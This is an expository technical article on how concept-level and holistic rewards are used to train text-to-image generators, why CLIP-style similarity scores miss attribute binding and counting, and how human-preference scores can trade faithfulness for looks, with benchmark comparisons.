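# Concept-level rewards for text-to-image models and how image-text scoring models fail

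## Text-to-image models, rewards and the errors at issue

A text-to-image model, or generator, is a machine-learning system that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Current examples include OpenAI's GPT-Image models, Google's Nano Banana models and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. A generator first learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. Its developers often then train it further to raise the scores that a second program gives its pictures. Each score, called a reward, is a number assigned to a prompt and a picture together.

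A holistic score is a single number for the whole picture. A concept-level reward depends on a separate check of each checkable item in the prompt (objects, attributes, counts, relations, styles, pieces of text). Developers use both to improve faithfulness, which is how fully and accurately a picture shows what the prompt asks for.

### How a generator makes a picture

Most text-to-image generators today are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both start from random noise and remove it over many small steps until a picture remains. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes how diffusion models are trained. A program adds a random amount of noise to a captioned picture and feeds the noisy picture and its caption to a neural network, which predicts a slightly cleaner version. Training minimizes the loss, which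 is the squared distance between this prediction and the correct one, averaged over pictures, captions and noise levels.

Flow models use a simpler recipe, which Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, set out in a few lines. Let $x_0$ be pure noise, $x_1$ a real picture and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. The mixture $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ lies on the straight line between the two, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the direction of that line from any point on it:

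$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

To make a picture, the program samples random noise and follows the predicted direction from $t=0$ to $t=1$ in small steps, with the prompt as an extra input at each step.

Autoregressive models represent a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of picture fragments. They predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, much as a language model predicts words. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the real picture.

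A diffusion or flow loss sums errors over all the values that encode the picture, and an autoregressive loss sums errors over tokens. The caption is only an input that makes the prediction easier, and no term in any of these losses corresponds to a cup, a colour or a number. If a training picture shows three cups on a large table and the network reconstructs two of them well but smears the third into the wood, the loss rises with the area and contrast of the smear. A slight error in the wood grain across the whole tabletop can raise the loss just as much.

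The captions also limit what users can control through the prompt. Black and colleagues give file size as an extreme case, because captions rarely mention it. The same problem probably affects number to a lesser degree, when a picture shows three cups but its caption reads only "cups on a table".

### Four errors in one prompt

The prompt "three red cups and a blue plate on a wooden table" names three kinds of object (cups, plate, table), three attributes (red, blue, wooden), two counts (three cups, one plate) and a relation (the cups and the plate are on the table). Each of these is a concept, and a generated image can fail to match any of them.

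A picture with the cups and the table but no plate has a missing object. Attribute binding means giving each attribute to the object the prompt assigns it to. A picture with three blue cups and a red plate has wrong attribute binding because the colours are swapped, and so does a picture in which just one of the three cups is blue. A picture with two or four cups has a wrong count. If the objects, colours and count are all right but the plate leans against a table leg, the picture has a wrong relation.

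The boundaries between these errors depend partly on how a checker's questions are worded. If an image shows two red cups and one blue one, the answer to "are there three cups?" is yes, and the answer to "are all the cups red?" is no. The answer to "are there three red cups?" is also no, but a benchmark might classify that as a counting error. This makes comparisons of error rates across benchmarks less precise.

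### What researchers do with a reward

The simplest way to use a reward is to generate several pictures for the same prompt, score them and keep the best, which leaves the generator unchanged. This takes extra computing for every prompt, and it cannot supply an object that is missing from all the pictures. Developers can also use the scores to train the generator further on its own pictures with the ordinary denoising loss, either keeping only those above a reward threshold or giving higher-scoring ones more weight. Black and colleagues tested such methods and found them less effective than reinforcement learning.

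Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. Black and colleagues treat each denoising step as a decision. The model starts with the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and its decision is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when a scoring program rates the finished picture. Each step is a random draw from a bell curve whose centre the network predicts, so a program can calculate the exact probability of each step, though not of the finished picture as a whole. Training then makes the steps that led to high-reward pictures more probable. The method uses only the reward's value, so the reward can come from any program that outputs a number, such as an object detector that counts cups.

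A raw reward is hard to interpret, because some prompts are easier than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers first developed for language models, deals with this by comparing pictures made for the same prompt. The generator makes a group of $G$ pictures, which receive rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and each picture's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

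$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four pictures of the cups and plate receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the steps that led to the best picture more likely and those that led to the worst less likely, and does neither for the middle two. Clipping limits how much one update can change the generator.

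If all four pictures lack the plate and score the same, every deviation from the mean is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce exactly the same advantages as the example above. When the pictures in a group are nearly equal in quality, small random scoring errors can therefore affect training as much as a real difference would.

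Flow models had to be adapted for GRPO because their sampling is deterministic. The same starting noise always gives the same picture, which leaves nothing to explore along the way. Flow-GRPO, which first brought GRPO to picture generation, adds random noise during sampling. Liu and colleagues stress that a weakness remains because every denoising step of a picture receives the same advantage. The early steps settle the layout and the late ones refine detail, but a missing plate counts equally against all of them, including those that rendered the cups well.

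The remaining way to use a reward relies on the scoring program's internal calculations. If the reward is a neural network, a program can compute how a tiny change in each part of the picture would change the score, and pass that gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, list ReFL and DRaFT as methods of this type. The gradient carries far more information than a single score, but it requires a reward that varies smoothly, which a detector's whole-number count does not. Hong and colleagues also report a hypothesis from earlier work that direct access to the gradient makes it easier for a generator to exploit a reward's flaws.

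Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original generator. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, c)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{original}}(x \mid c)\right)$$

where $x$ is the picture and $c$ the prompt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the pictures that the new generator tends to make differ from those the original would make, and is zero when the two behave identically. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. With a high price, the generator changes only where the reward rises a good deal, and it stays close to the natural-looking pictures it learned in its first training. The penalty applies to all change alike, however. Learning to include the plate costs something too, and a flaw in the reward that the generator can exploit with only a small change remains cheap to exploit.

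### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The flaws matter because nobody can write faithfulness as a formula. Every reward in use is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want that can differ from it. Hong and colleagues contrast pictures with mathematics problems, where a program can often check the answer. They sort the proxy rewards for pictures into those that predict human preference, those built on object detectors, and those from vision-language models, which take a picture and text and produce text or a score.

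Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while doing worse, or no better, at the true objective it stands for. Hong and colleagues use a slightly narrower definition, which requires performance on the true objective to get worse. The wider definition also covers training that raises the score but leaves the pictures as unfaithful as before. Suppose the reward for the example prompt is 1 whenever a detector finds at least three red cups and a blue plate. A picture with nine red cups and a blue plate then gets the full reward. If training makes such pictures more common, the average reward rises and the counts get worse. This can happen without any intention, because the update favours whatever scored well.

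### How often the strongest generators still fail

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, a benchmark from the Qwen-Image team, that current generators have "largely saturated basic prompt following". This is fairly accurate for short prompts with a few objects, with attribute binding as the main exception, but not for long or exacting prompts.

GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, covers the short prompts. Its official judge is an object detector, Mask2Former, according to *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), and the checks concern which objects are present, how many, in what colours and in what positions. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) gives accuracy by skill, and subtracting each figure from 100% yields these failure rates:

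| Error on GenEval | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Qwen-Image | Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts | Best system in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two objects missing | 49% | 8% | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Wrong count | 56% | 15% | 11% | 7% | 6% |
| Wrong position | 93% | 25% | 24% | 13% | 7% |
| Colour on the wrong object | 83% | 39% | 23% | 17% | 14% |

The paper's own system, built on Qwen-Image, performs best. Colour binding is still its most frequent error, in about one picture in seven, and missing objects are its least frequent.

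These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the generators follow prompts. GPT-Image-1 and Qwen-Image date from 2025, so their newer successors may do better, but part of the gains comes from rewriting the prompt before generation. In *Lens* (2026), which presents another generator, the instructions for the rewriting model say the new prompt should be easy to render "in a way that GenEval can verify", whereas ordinary users do not write prompts to suit a detector. Flow-GRPO and other methods have also used GenEval as a training reward, and a high score is weaker evidence of general faithfulness when the generator was trained on the test's own checks.

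*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Tencent's Weixin, tests newer generators with longer prompts and a checklist of yes/no questions for each. It uses the vision-language model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-FP8 as the judge. On prompts that test attribute binding, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 each passed 97% of the checks, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 passed 95%. On spatial prompts, the first two again passed 97% and Seedream 4.5 passed 96%.

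The 3% failure rate is per check, averaged over easy and hard questions, and most prompts involve several checks. The benchmark has nearly 18,000 questions for 2,000 general prompts, or about nine each. If every check passed 97% of the time independently, a picture would pass all nine about 76% of the time. The figure would be 40% with thirty checks, which is roughly the number per prompt in *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a set of 310 difficult prompts from real users. Errors tend to cluster in the same pictures, so the true share of flawless pictures is probably higher than these estimates, though still well below 97%.

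Liang and colleagues report that counting and negation (leaving something out on request) were the weakest skills across all the generators they tested. Their examples also show binding failures in the strongest generators. For a prompt with five mariachi musicians, each with a particular instrument, both GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 4.5 dropped instruments or gave them to the wrong player. GPT-Image-2 also produced the usual yellow-green tennis ball when the prompt specified a white one.

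Failure rates are far higher on prompts that researchers chose for their difficulty. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 of them, such as a request for 23 dice that sum to 131. The vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash acts as the judge and first answers easy questions about the picture. For most of the hard questions, a program draws boxes or lines on the picture, the judge confirms that they are in the right place, and a fixed script counts or measures. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture satisfies every constraint. Nano Banana Pro, the best text-to-image model in the test, scored 23.9 overall and 17.1 on quantity and precision, so it failed about five in six of the quantity and precision tasks. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 and 13.2.

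These scores are little guide to how generators handle simple prompts, such as a request for three cups on a table. The quantity tasks include exact angles and instrument readings as well as large counts, and Hu and colleagues discarded prompts that were too easy for the five generators used for screening. They state that the scores do not represent performance on easy prompts. When they had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score on quantity and precision rose from 13.2 to 24.3 with the same generator and judge. Some failures on hard prompts therefore seem to come from working out what the picture should contain, and a better prompt can fix those. About three-quarters of the quantity tasks still failed after the rewriting.

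## Why image-text similarity scores miss binding and number

CLIPScore, the best-known similarity score, is a holistic measure of how close a picture and a text lie in a shared representation. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for judging captions of photographs. Researchers also use it to judge whether a generated picture matches its prompt, and as a reward. It detects most wrong objects but often misses wrong counts and colours on the wrong object.

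### How CLIPScore and BLIP's matching score work

CLIPScore relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. CLIP has two encoders, which are neural networks that turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers). One encoder processes the picture and the other processes the text, and neither has access to the other's input. In the version that Hessel and colleagues used, each vector has 512 numbers. The score depends on the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector $v$ and the text's vector $c$:

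$$\cos(v, c) = \frac{v \cdot c}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert}, \qquad \text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(v, c),\, 0)$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Hessel and colleagues generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, which the factor of 2.5 stretches to roughly 0 to 1.

CLIP learned its vectors through contrastive training. A program takes a batch of $N$ pictures with their captions and computes the cosine of every picture with every caption, including the mismatched ones. Training then minimizes

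$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i, c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(v_i, c_j)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i, c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(v_j, c_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for picture $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right picture for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ is a small number that sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects these probabilities.

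The resulting score, CLIPScore, identifies objects well. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions, one correct and one with a wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". It ranked the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time (chance is 50%). It also agreed with one set of expert caption ratings slightly better than did earlier measures that compare a caption with human-written ones.

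BLIP, a vision-language model that Salesforce released in 2022, has both a contrastive score like CLIP's and a matching score. To compute the matching score, its text network processes the caption while drawing on separate patches of the picture, so the word "red" can interact with the patches that show the cup before the model produces a score. A classifier then outputs the probability $p$ that the picture and caption belong together. Training minimizes $-\log p$ for true pairs and $-\log(1-p)$ for false ones. CLIP doesn't allow this interaction between words and patches, because it combines the caption and picture only in the final cosine similarity.

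### The argument that contrastive training neglects binding

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, argue that CLIP's weakness comes from its training objective. A bag-of-words model is one whose output depends on which words a text contains and not on their order. The argument runs as follows:

1. Contrastive training only requires the true caption to score above the other captions in the batch, and the true picture above the other pictures.
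2. The other captions usually describe unrelated pictures in different words, so the set of words in a caption is normally enough to pick it out.
3. When the set of words is enough, the loss is already close to zero, and a model that also used word order could hardly lower it further.
4. Only word order separates "a red cup and a blue plate" from "a blue cup and a red plate".
5. A model can therefore do very well in training and still give these two captions nearly the same score for any picture.

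The first step follows from the definition of the loss. The evidence for the second comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who shuffled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval datasets, so that "the grass is eating the horse" became "eating the grass horse the". Most models still matched captions to pictures almost as well, and the same was true when the researchers cut the pictures into strips or nine tiles and shuffled those. The datasets were test sets, not CLIP's training batches, and the researchers present the link to training as a hypothesis.

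Little is left to learn in the third step. Suppose a batch holds the picture of the red cup and blue plate, its caption, and captions about a dog, two cyclists and a bowl of soup. The picture's cosine is 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10 with the others. With $\tau = 0.01$, the right caption gets a probability of 0.9999997, and the loss for choosing the caption is about 0.0000003. If the batch also held the caption with the colours swapped, and its cosine was also 0.30, the probability would fall to 0.5 and the loss would rise to 0.69. Training would then strongly push the two captions' scores apart, but such pairs rarely occur in the same batch by chance.

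Similarity scores miss number for a slightly different reason. "Three cups" and "two cups" contain different words, so a bag-of-words model could in principle tell them apart. But if no other caption in the batch mentions cups, the word "cups" is enough to identify the right caption, and the number adds almost no information. Many captions also leave the number out. Contrastive training therefore probably provides only a weak signal for counting, though still more than it provides for binding, which is almost none.

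None of this proves that CLIP fails at either task, because a model can learn things that its training does not strictly require.

### Tests with the same words in a different order

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, tested binding and relations with 400 examples written by experts. Each has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". A model gets the caption point if it scores the right caption higher for both pictures, and the picture point if it scores the right picture higher for both captions. These are the percentages of examples that earned each point:

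| Scorer | Right caption for both pictures | Right picture for both captions | Both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| FLAVA, contrastive score | 25.25 | 13.50 | 9.00 |
| FLAVA, matching score | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |

The picture column matters most for training generators, because a method such as GRPO compares several pictures made for one prompt. CLIP scored well below chance in that column. A model can score below chance by giving the same picture the higher score for both captions, which is right for one caption and wrong for the other. CLIP never earned both points on examples whose pictures came from a single photo series, where the two look very similar.

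FLAVA is a useful comparison because it has both a contrastive score and a matching score like BLIP's. The matching score did better in every column, which suggests that processing the picture and text together helps. But the matching score was still below chance in the picture column.

Winoground tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis which found that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. Some of CLIP's errors on Winoground may therefore have little to do with binding.

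Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger test, called ARO, from photographs with labelled objects. In 28,748 cases, a model had to choose between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP was right 62% of the time, FLAVA 73% and BLIP 88%, where guessing would score 50%. BLIP did much worse on relations, scoring 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs. For one picture, BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

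The attribute scores may be too high, because a model that favours plausible sentences would often pick the right caption without using the picture. For example, it would choose a caption that mentions an open door over one that mentions an open cat.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) avoids most of this problem by using computer-made scenes, in which a red cube is as plausible as a blue one. CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped, which is the closest test to the cup and plate example. It did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, with an accuracy of 56% on scenes of simple coloured shapes, and 51% and 50% on two sets of scenes with animals.

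### Tests of counting, and results from 2025 and 2026

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, tested how well scores judge counting in generated pictures. They wrote prompts for one to six objects of 25 kinds, made 50 pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and had three people label each picture as good or bad. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good picture above a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt, where 0.5 is chance.

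CLIP averaged 0.595 on the counting prompts and reached 0.717 on prompts for two different objects, such as a bird and an umbrella. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP is better at telling which objects are present than how many there are. BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, averaged 0.565 on the counting prompts, but Kim and colleagues describe its score as a cosine score, so this result is not evidence against BLIP's matching score.

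CLIP's results also worsen as the number of objects grows. Averaging the individual AUROCs that Kim and colleagues report gives 0.68 for two objects, 0.62 for three, 0.58 for four, 0.55 for five and 0.57 for six. For the prompt with three cups, the AUROC was 0.22, so a bad picture usually scored higher than a good one. That result comes from a single prompt with 50 pictures and may be partly chance, but a generator trained on these scores would still have learned to make the wrong number of cups.

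A more recent comparison, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 automatic scores against human ratings of 2,400 generated pictures and also found that CLIPScore agrees poorly with people on number and colour. It measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. CLIPScore's correlation was 0.223 for number and 0.282 for colour, but 0.535 for texture. The highest correlations for number (0.526) and colour (0.772) both came from methods that answer questions about the picture.

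*Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, August 2026) reports a correlation of 0.276 for CLIPScore on 800 pictures. VQAScore, which uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt, reached 0.707. The paper notes that many influential projects have continued to use CLIPScore despite its known weaknesses. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) identifies negation as another weakness, so CLIPScore may also misjudge pictures for a prompt such as "a table without a plate".

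The comparisons by Kasaei and Chen use pictures from older generators, which often make larger mistakes than current ones, so CLIPScore might do even worse on new pictures. They also leave out newer contrastive encoders such as SigLIP 2. The results are strong evidence against the standard CLIPScore, but much weaker evidence about newer encoders.

### Whether better training or larger encoders would help

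If CLIP neglects binding because its training batches contain no confusing captions, adding some, known as hard negatives, should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on batches that included both captions with reordered words and pictures that closely resembled one another. They report significant improvements on attributes and relations, which supports their explanation of the weakness.

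A scoring model can improve on caption tests without becoming a better reward. Reordered captions often read badly, so the model can learn to reject them without checking the picture. That would make it more accurate at choosing between captions, but it would not help train a generator, because every picture in a training group has the same prompt. A more relevant test gives the model a fixed caption and checks whether it picks the right picture.

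Thrush and colleagues tested two older models, VSE++ and VSRN, whose training loss already focused on the most confusing wrong image-caption pair. The models got both Winoground points on at most 4.5% of examples. This is only weak evidence against training on hard negatives, because the models were trained on roughly 110,000 pictures or fewer, and the most confusing wrong pair in an ordinary batch rarely contains the same caption with its words rearranged.

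A larger encoder trained with the same objective still gains little from learning binding, although Hessel and colleagues expected larger versions of CLIP to work better. More data did not make up for this on Winoground either. VinVL, which processes pictures and text together, learned from about 1.9 million pictures and beat CLIP, which had learned from 400 million, in all three columns. In the counting test by Kim and colleagues, PickScore, which builds on a larger CLIP, reached 0.731, but it also learned from people's choices between pictures, so the gain may not come from size.

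A more basic objection is that the text encoder may lose the information before any comparison. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained generators that differed only in their text encoder and scored the pictures with a version of VQAScore. The average score was 0.622 with CLIP's text encoder and 0.741 with T5-XXL, which was trained only on text. On counting prompts, the scores were 0.529 and 0.677.

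T5-XXL is about 13 times the size of CLIP's text encoder, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Size cannot fully explain the results, because gte-Qwen2, an encoder with 7 billion parameters, averaged only 0.482. These experiments also test how well a generator can use an encoder's output, whereas CLIPScore uses that output as a single vector for the whole text.

Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether CLIP's vectors contain the binding between objects and attributes. They froze CLIP's encoders and trained a linear classifier for each object to predict its colour or other attribute from the vector alone. The test scenes used combinations of object and attribute that were absent from the training data. On the coloured shapes, the classifiers were 96% accurate with image vectors and 100% accurate with text vectors, compared with about 12% for guessing. Both vectors therefore contained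 the binding, even though CLIP could barely choose the right caption for the same kind of scene.

The result for pictures is more convincing than the result for text. As a control, the researchers trained encoders only to recognize which attributes were present, without linking them to objects. Classifiers still reached 85% accuracy using the control encoders' text vectors, but only 66% using their picture vectors.

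The cosine score can lose information that both vectors contain. If $v$ is the picture's vector and $c$ is the caption's, both of length 1, the score is the dot product $v \cdot c$. Swapping the colours in the caption changes $c$ by $\delta$, so the score changes by $v \cdot \delta$. When $v$ is perpendicular to $\delta$, this change is zero and the two captions get the same score, even if $v$ encodes the binding along other directions. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained a matrix $A$, using captions with swapped attributes, and replaced $v \cdot c$ with $v \cdot (Ac)$. They report significant gains on three sets of real photographs without retraining either encoder.

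For scenes with a few clear objects, this evidence suggests that the encoders mostly keep the binding information and that the comparison loses it. Text encoders may still be a limit for long, complicated prompts like those Wang and colleagues used.

### Scoring a picture against altered prompts

Kim and colleagues proposed a remedy, TextNorm, that keeps the existing score but changes what it measures. For a prompt $x_0$, a language model or a simple rule writes similar prompts $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ with different meanings. For "four cars on the street", these might ask for two, three, five or six cars. The reward model $r$ scores the picture $y$ against all of them, and the new reward is

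$$r^X(x_0, y) = \frac{e^{r(x_0, y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0, y)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{r(x_i, y)/\tau}}$$

This is high only if the picture fits the original prompt clearly better than it fits the altered ones.

Kim and colleagues list CLIP's scores for two sample pictures and the prompt "a deer and an orange". The first picture has a cosine of 0.385 with the prompt and cosines from 0.314 to 0.368 with "a deer", "a deer and two oranges", "a deer-like orange" and "an orange-like deer". The second has a cosine of 0.301 with the prompt but 0.321 with "an orange-like deer". With $\tau = 0.01$ (chosen here for illustration), the new rewards are about 0.82 and 0.07. The rewards differ much more than the cosines because the second picture scores higher with some of the wrong prompts than with the right one.

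The calculation also removes anything that changes the score equally for every prompt. Suppose the score is $a(y) + b(x, y)$, where $a$ depends only on the picture and $b$ on how well it fits the prompt. The factor $e^{a(y)/\tau}$ then appears in every term of the fraction and cancels, so a generator cannot raise this reward by increasing $a(y)$ alone.

The method cannot supply information that the original score lacks, however. If a score is the same for "a red cup and a blue plate" and for the version with the colours swapped, including the swapped prompt limits the new reward to at most 0.5. That limit applies equally to pictures with the right colours and pictures with the wrong ones. Normalizing CLIPScore alone would therefore probably do little for binding. Kim and colleagues instead combined normalized versions of PickScore and ImageReward, a BLIP-based score that also learned from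 human judgements. These are the AUROC results:

| Score | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm, combining ImageReward and PickScore | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

Counting improved the most over the better of the two original scores, which makes sense because it is easy to write prompts with other numbers. Normalization alone explains only a small part of the overall gain. Averaged over all prompts, normalizing PickScore raised its AUROC from 0.764 to 0.780, and adding the second reward model raised it to 0.822. The choice of altered prompts also matters a lot, since normalizing over random prompts lowered the AUROC to 0.641.

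Kim and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the different rewards and had people compare the pictures. When the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring pictures, using the ordinary loss weighted by reward, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on how well pictures matched the prompt. Picture quality was similar or slightly better. The test used only 30 prompts, which came from the benchmark the researchers had used to tune TextNorm.

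Reinforcement learning improved prompt matching more, but picture quality fell. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because the people who labelled the benchmark mainly judged the match. Normalization may be another cause. General picture quality tends to raise the score for every prompt, so it belongs largely to $a(y)$, which normalization cancels. Training a generator on the normalized reward would then do little to preserve picture quality.

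## What human-preference scores reward instead of faithfulness

A preference score is a holistic score from a model that learned to predict which of two pictures people choose. Examples include ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 (HPS stands for Human Preference Score). Kim and colleagues combined ImageReward and PickScore in TextNorm. People choose pictures for their looks as well as their content, and a recorded choice does not show which decided it.

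### How researchers train preference scores

The training data are people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics, links these choices to a score. If $r(x, A)$ is the score of picture $A$ for prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

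Training adjusts the scoring network to minimize $-\log P$ for the choices people made. Suppose picture A scores 1.2 and picture B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. If 70% of people choose A, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

Only the difference between two pictures' scores matters, since adding 10 to both doesn't change the probability that a person prefers one to the other. No single score therefore means that a picture contains everything the prompt asks for. If the prompt asks for a plate and both pictures lack one, the person still has to choose a picture, and the choice contains no information about plates.

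*Arena-T2I Hard* and *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an audit of reward models, describe where the four scores come from:

| Score | Network it builds on | Human judgements | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | About 137,000 expert rankings | Match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then overall rank |
| PickScore | CLIP | About 500,000 choices by users of a web app | Which picture they preferred |
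| HPSv2 | CLIP | Rankings of pictures from ten generators | Match to the prompt and picture quality, with quality taking precedence |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model | About 1 million choices | Both looks and faithfulness |

The HPSv2 instructions put looks first, so an annotator who followed them would often have ranked an attractive picture that lacked a requested object above a dull one that included it. PickScore and HPSv2 also build on CLIP, whose cosine score often fails to reflect which object has which colour. Even when people chose a picture because its colours were right, training on that choice may not teach these two scores to reward correct colours. HPSv3 is less limited in this way because its network processes the picture and the text together.

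### How good looks can make up for a missing plate

Suppose people's choices imply that including the blue plate adds 0.5 to a picture's score and good lighting adds 1.2. A well-lit picture without the plate then scores 0.7 more than a poorly lit one with the plate, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 67% of people would choose the well-lit picture. This may accurately predict what people choose.

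Scoring good lighting above the plate becomes a problem when the score is used as a training reward. For example, a GRPO group might contain one picture of each kind: neither feature (0), the plate only (0.5), good lighting only (1.2) and both (1.7). Their advantages are about −1.31, −0.54, 0.54 and 1.31, so training makes the well-lit picture without the plate more likely and the dull picture with the plate less likely.

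The plate still helps on average in this group, because the picture with both features has the highest advantage. But if the generator rarely produces both features together, most groups contain only dull pictures with the plate and well-lit pictures without it, and training removes the plate. The same preference score could therefore improve faithfulness in one generator and harm it in another, depending partly on which pictures each already makes.

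### Popular generators and faithful generators

*Arena-T2I Hard*, a benchmark that researchers at Arena Intelligence and UCLA released in June 2026, compares faithfulness with popularity. Its 310 prompts were submitted between January and March 2026 to a public website where users enter a prompt and vote on the resulting pictures. The researchers selected the prompts that were longest and broke down into the most yes/no questions. They average about 430 words and 30 questions each, and a generator's score is the share of questions answered "yes". Questions about an object's attributes count as failed if the object is missing.

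The table shows the scores of the 11 systems, their scores on DSG (an older question-based benchmark with simpler prompts) and their places in the public ranking by users' votes:

| System | Hard prompts | DSG | Place in public ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 0.946 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.934 | 8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.796 | 0.942 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.914 | 29 |
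| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 0.917 | 21 |
| Nano Banana | 0.768 | 0.921 | 14 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.722 | 0.938 | 27 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 0.928 | 17 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 0.947 on DPG-Bench, 0.913 on DSG | 22 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.837 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 0.855 | 42 |

DPG-Bench is another older benchmark, on which all 11 systems scored between 0.894 and 0.970.

*Arena-T2I Hard* correctly concludes that a high public ranking does not guarantee faithfulness, but the two are related. Across the 11 systems, the Spearman correlation between the public votes and the faithfulness scores is about 0.64. Recraft V4 and HunyuanImage 3.0 account for most of the disagreement. Recraft V4 was 29th in the public ranking but 4th of the 11 in faithfulness, while HunyuanImage 3.0 was 15th in the public ranking and 10th in faithfulness.

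The public ranking and the benchmark may disagree partly because the ranking covers everything users ask for, while the benchmark covers only the hardest requests. Recraft V4 ranks 8th of the 11 on DSG, though the differences there are small, so its faithfulness may stand out only on long prompts. HunyuanImage 3.0 is last on DSG too, which makes it the clearer case of a generator that is more popular than it is faithful.

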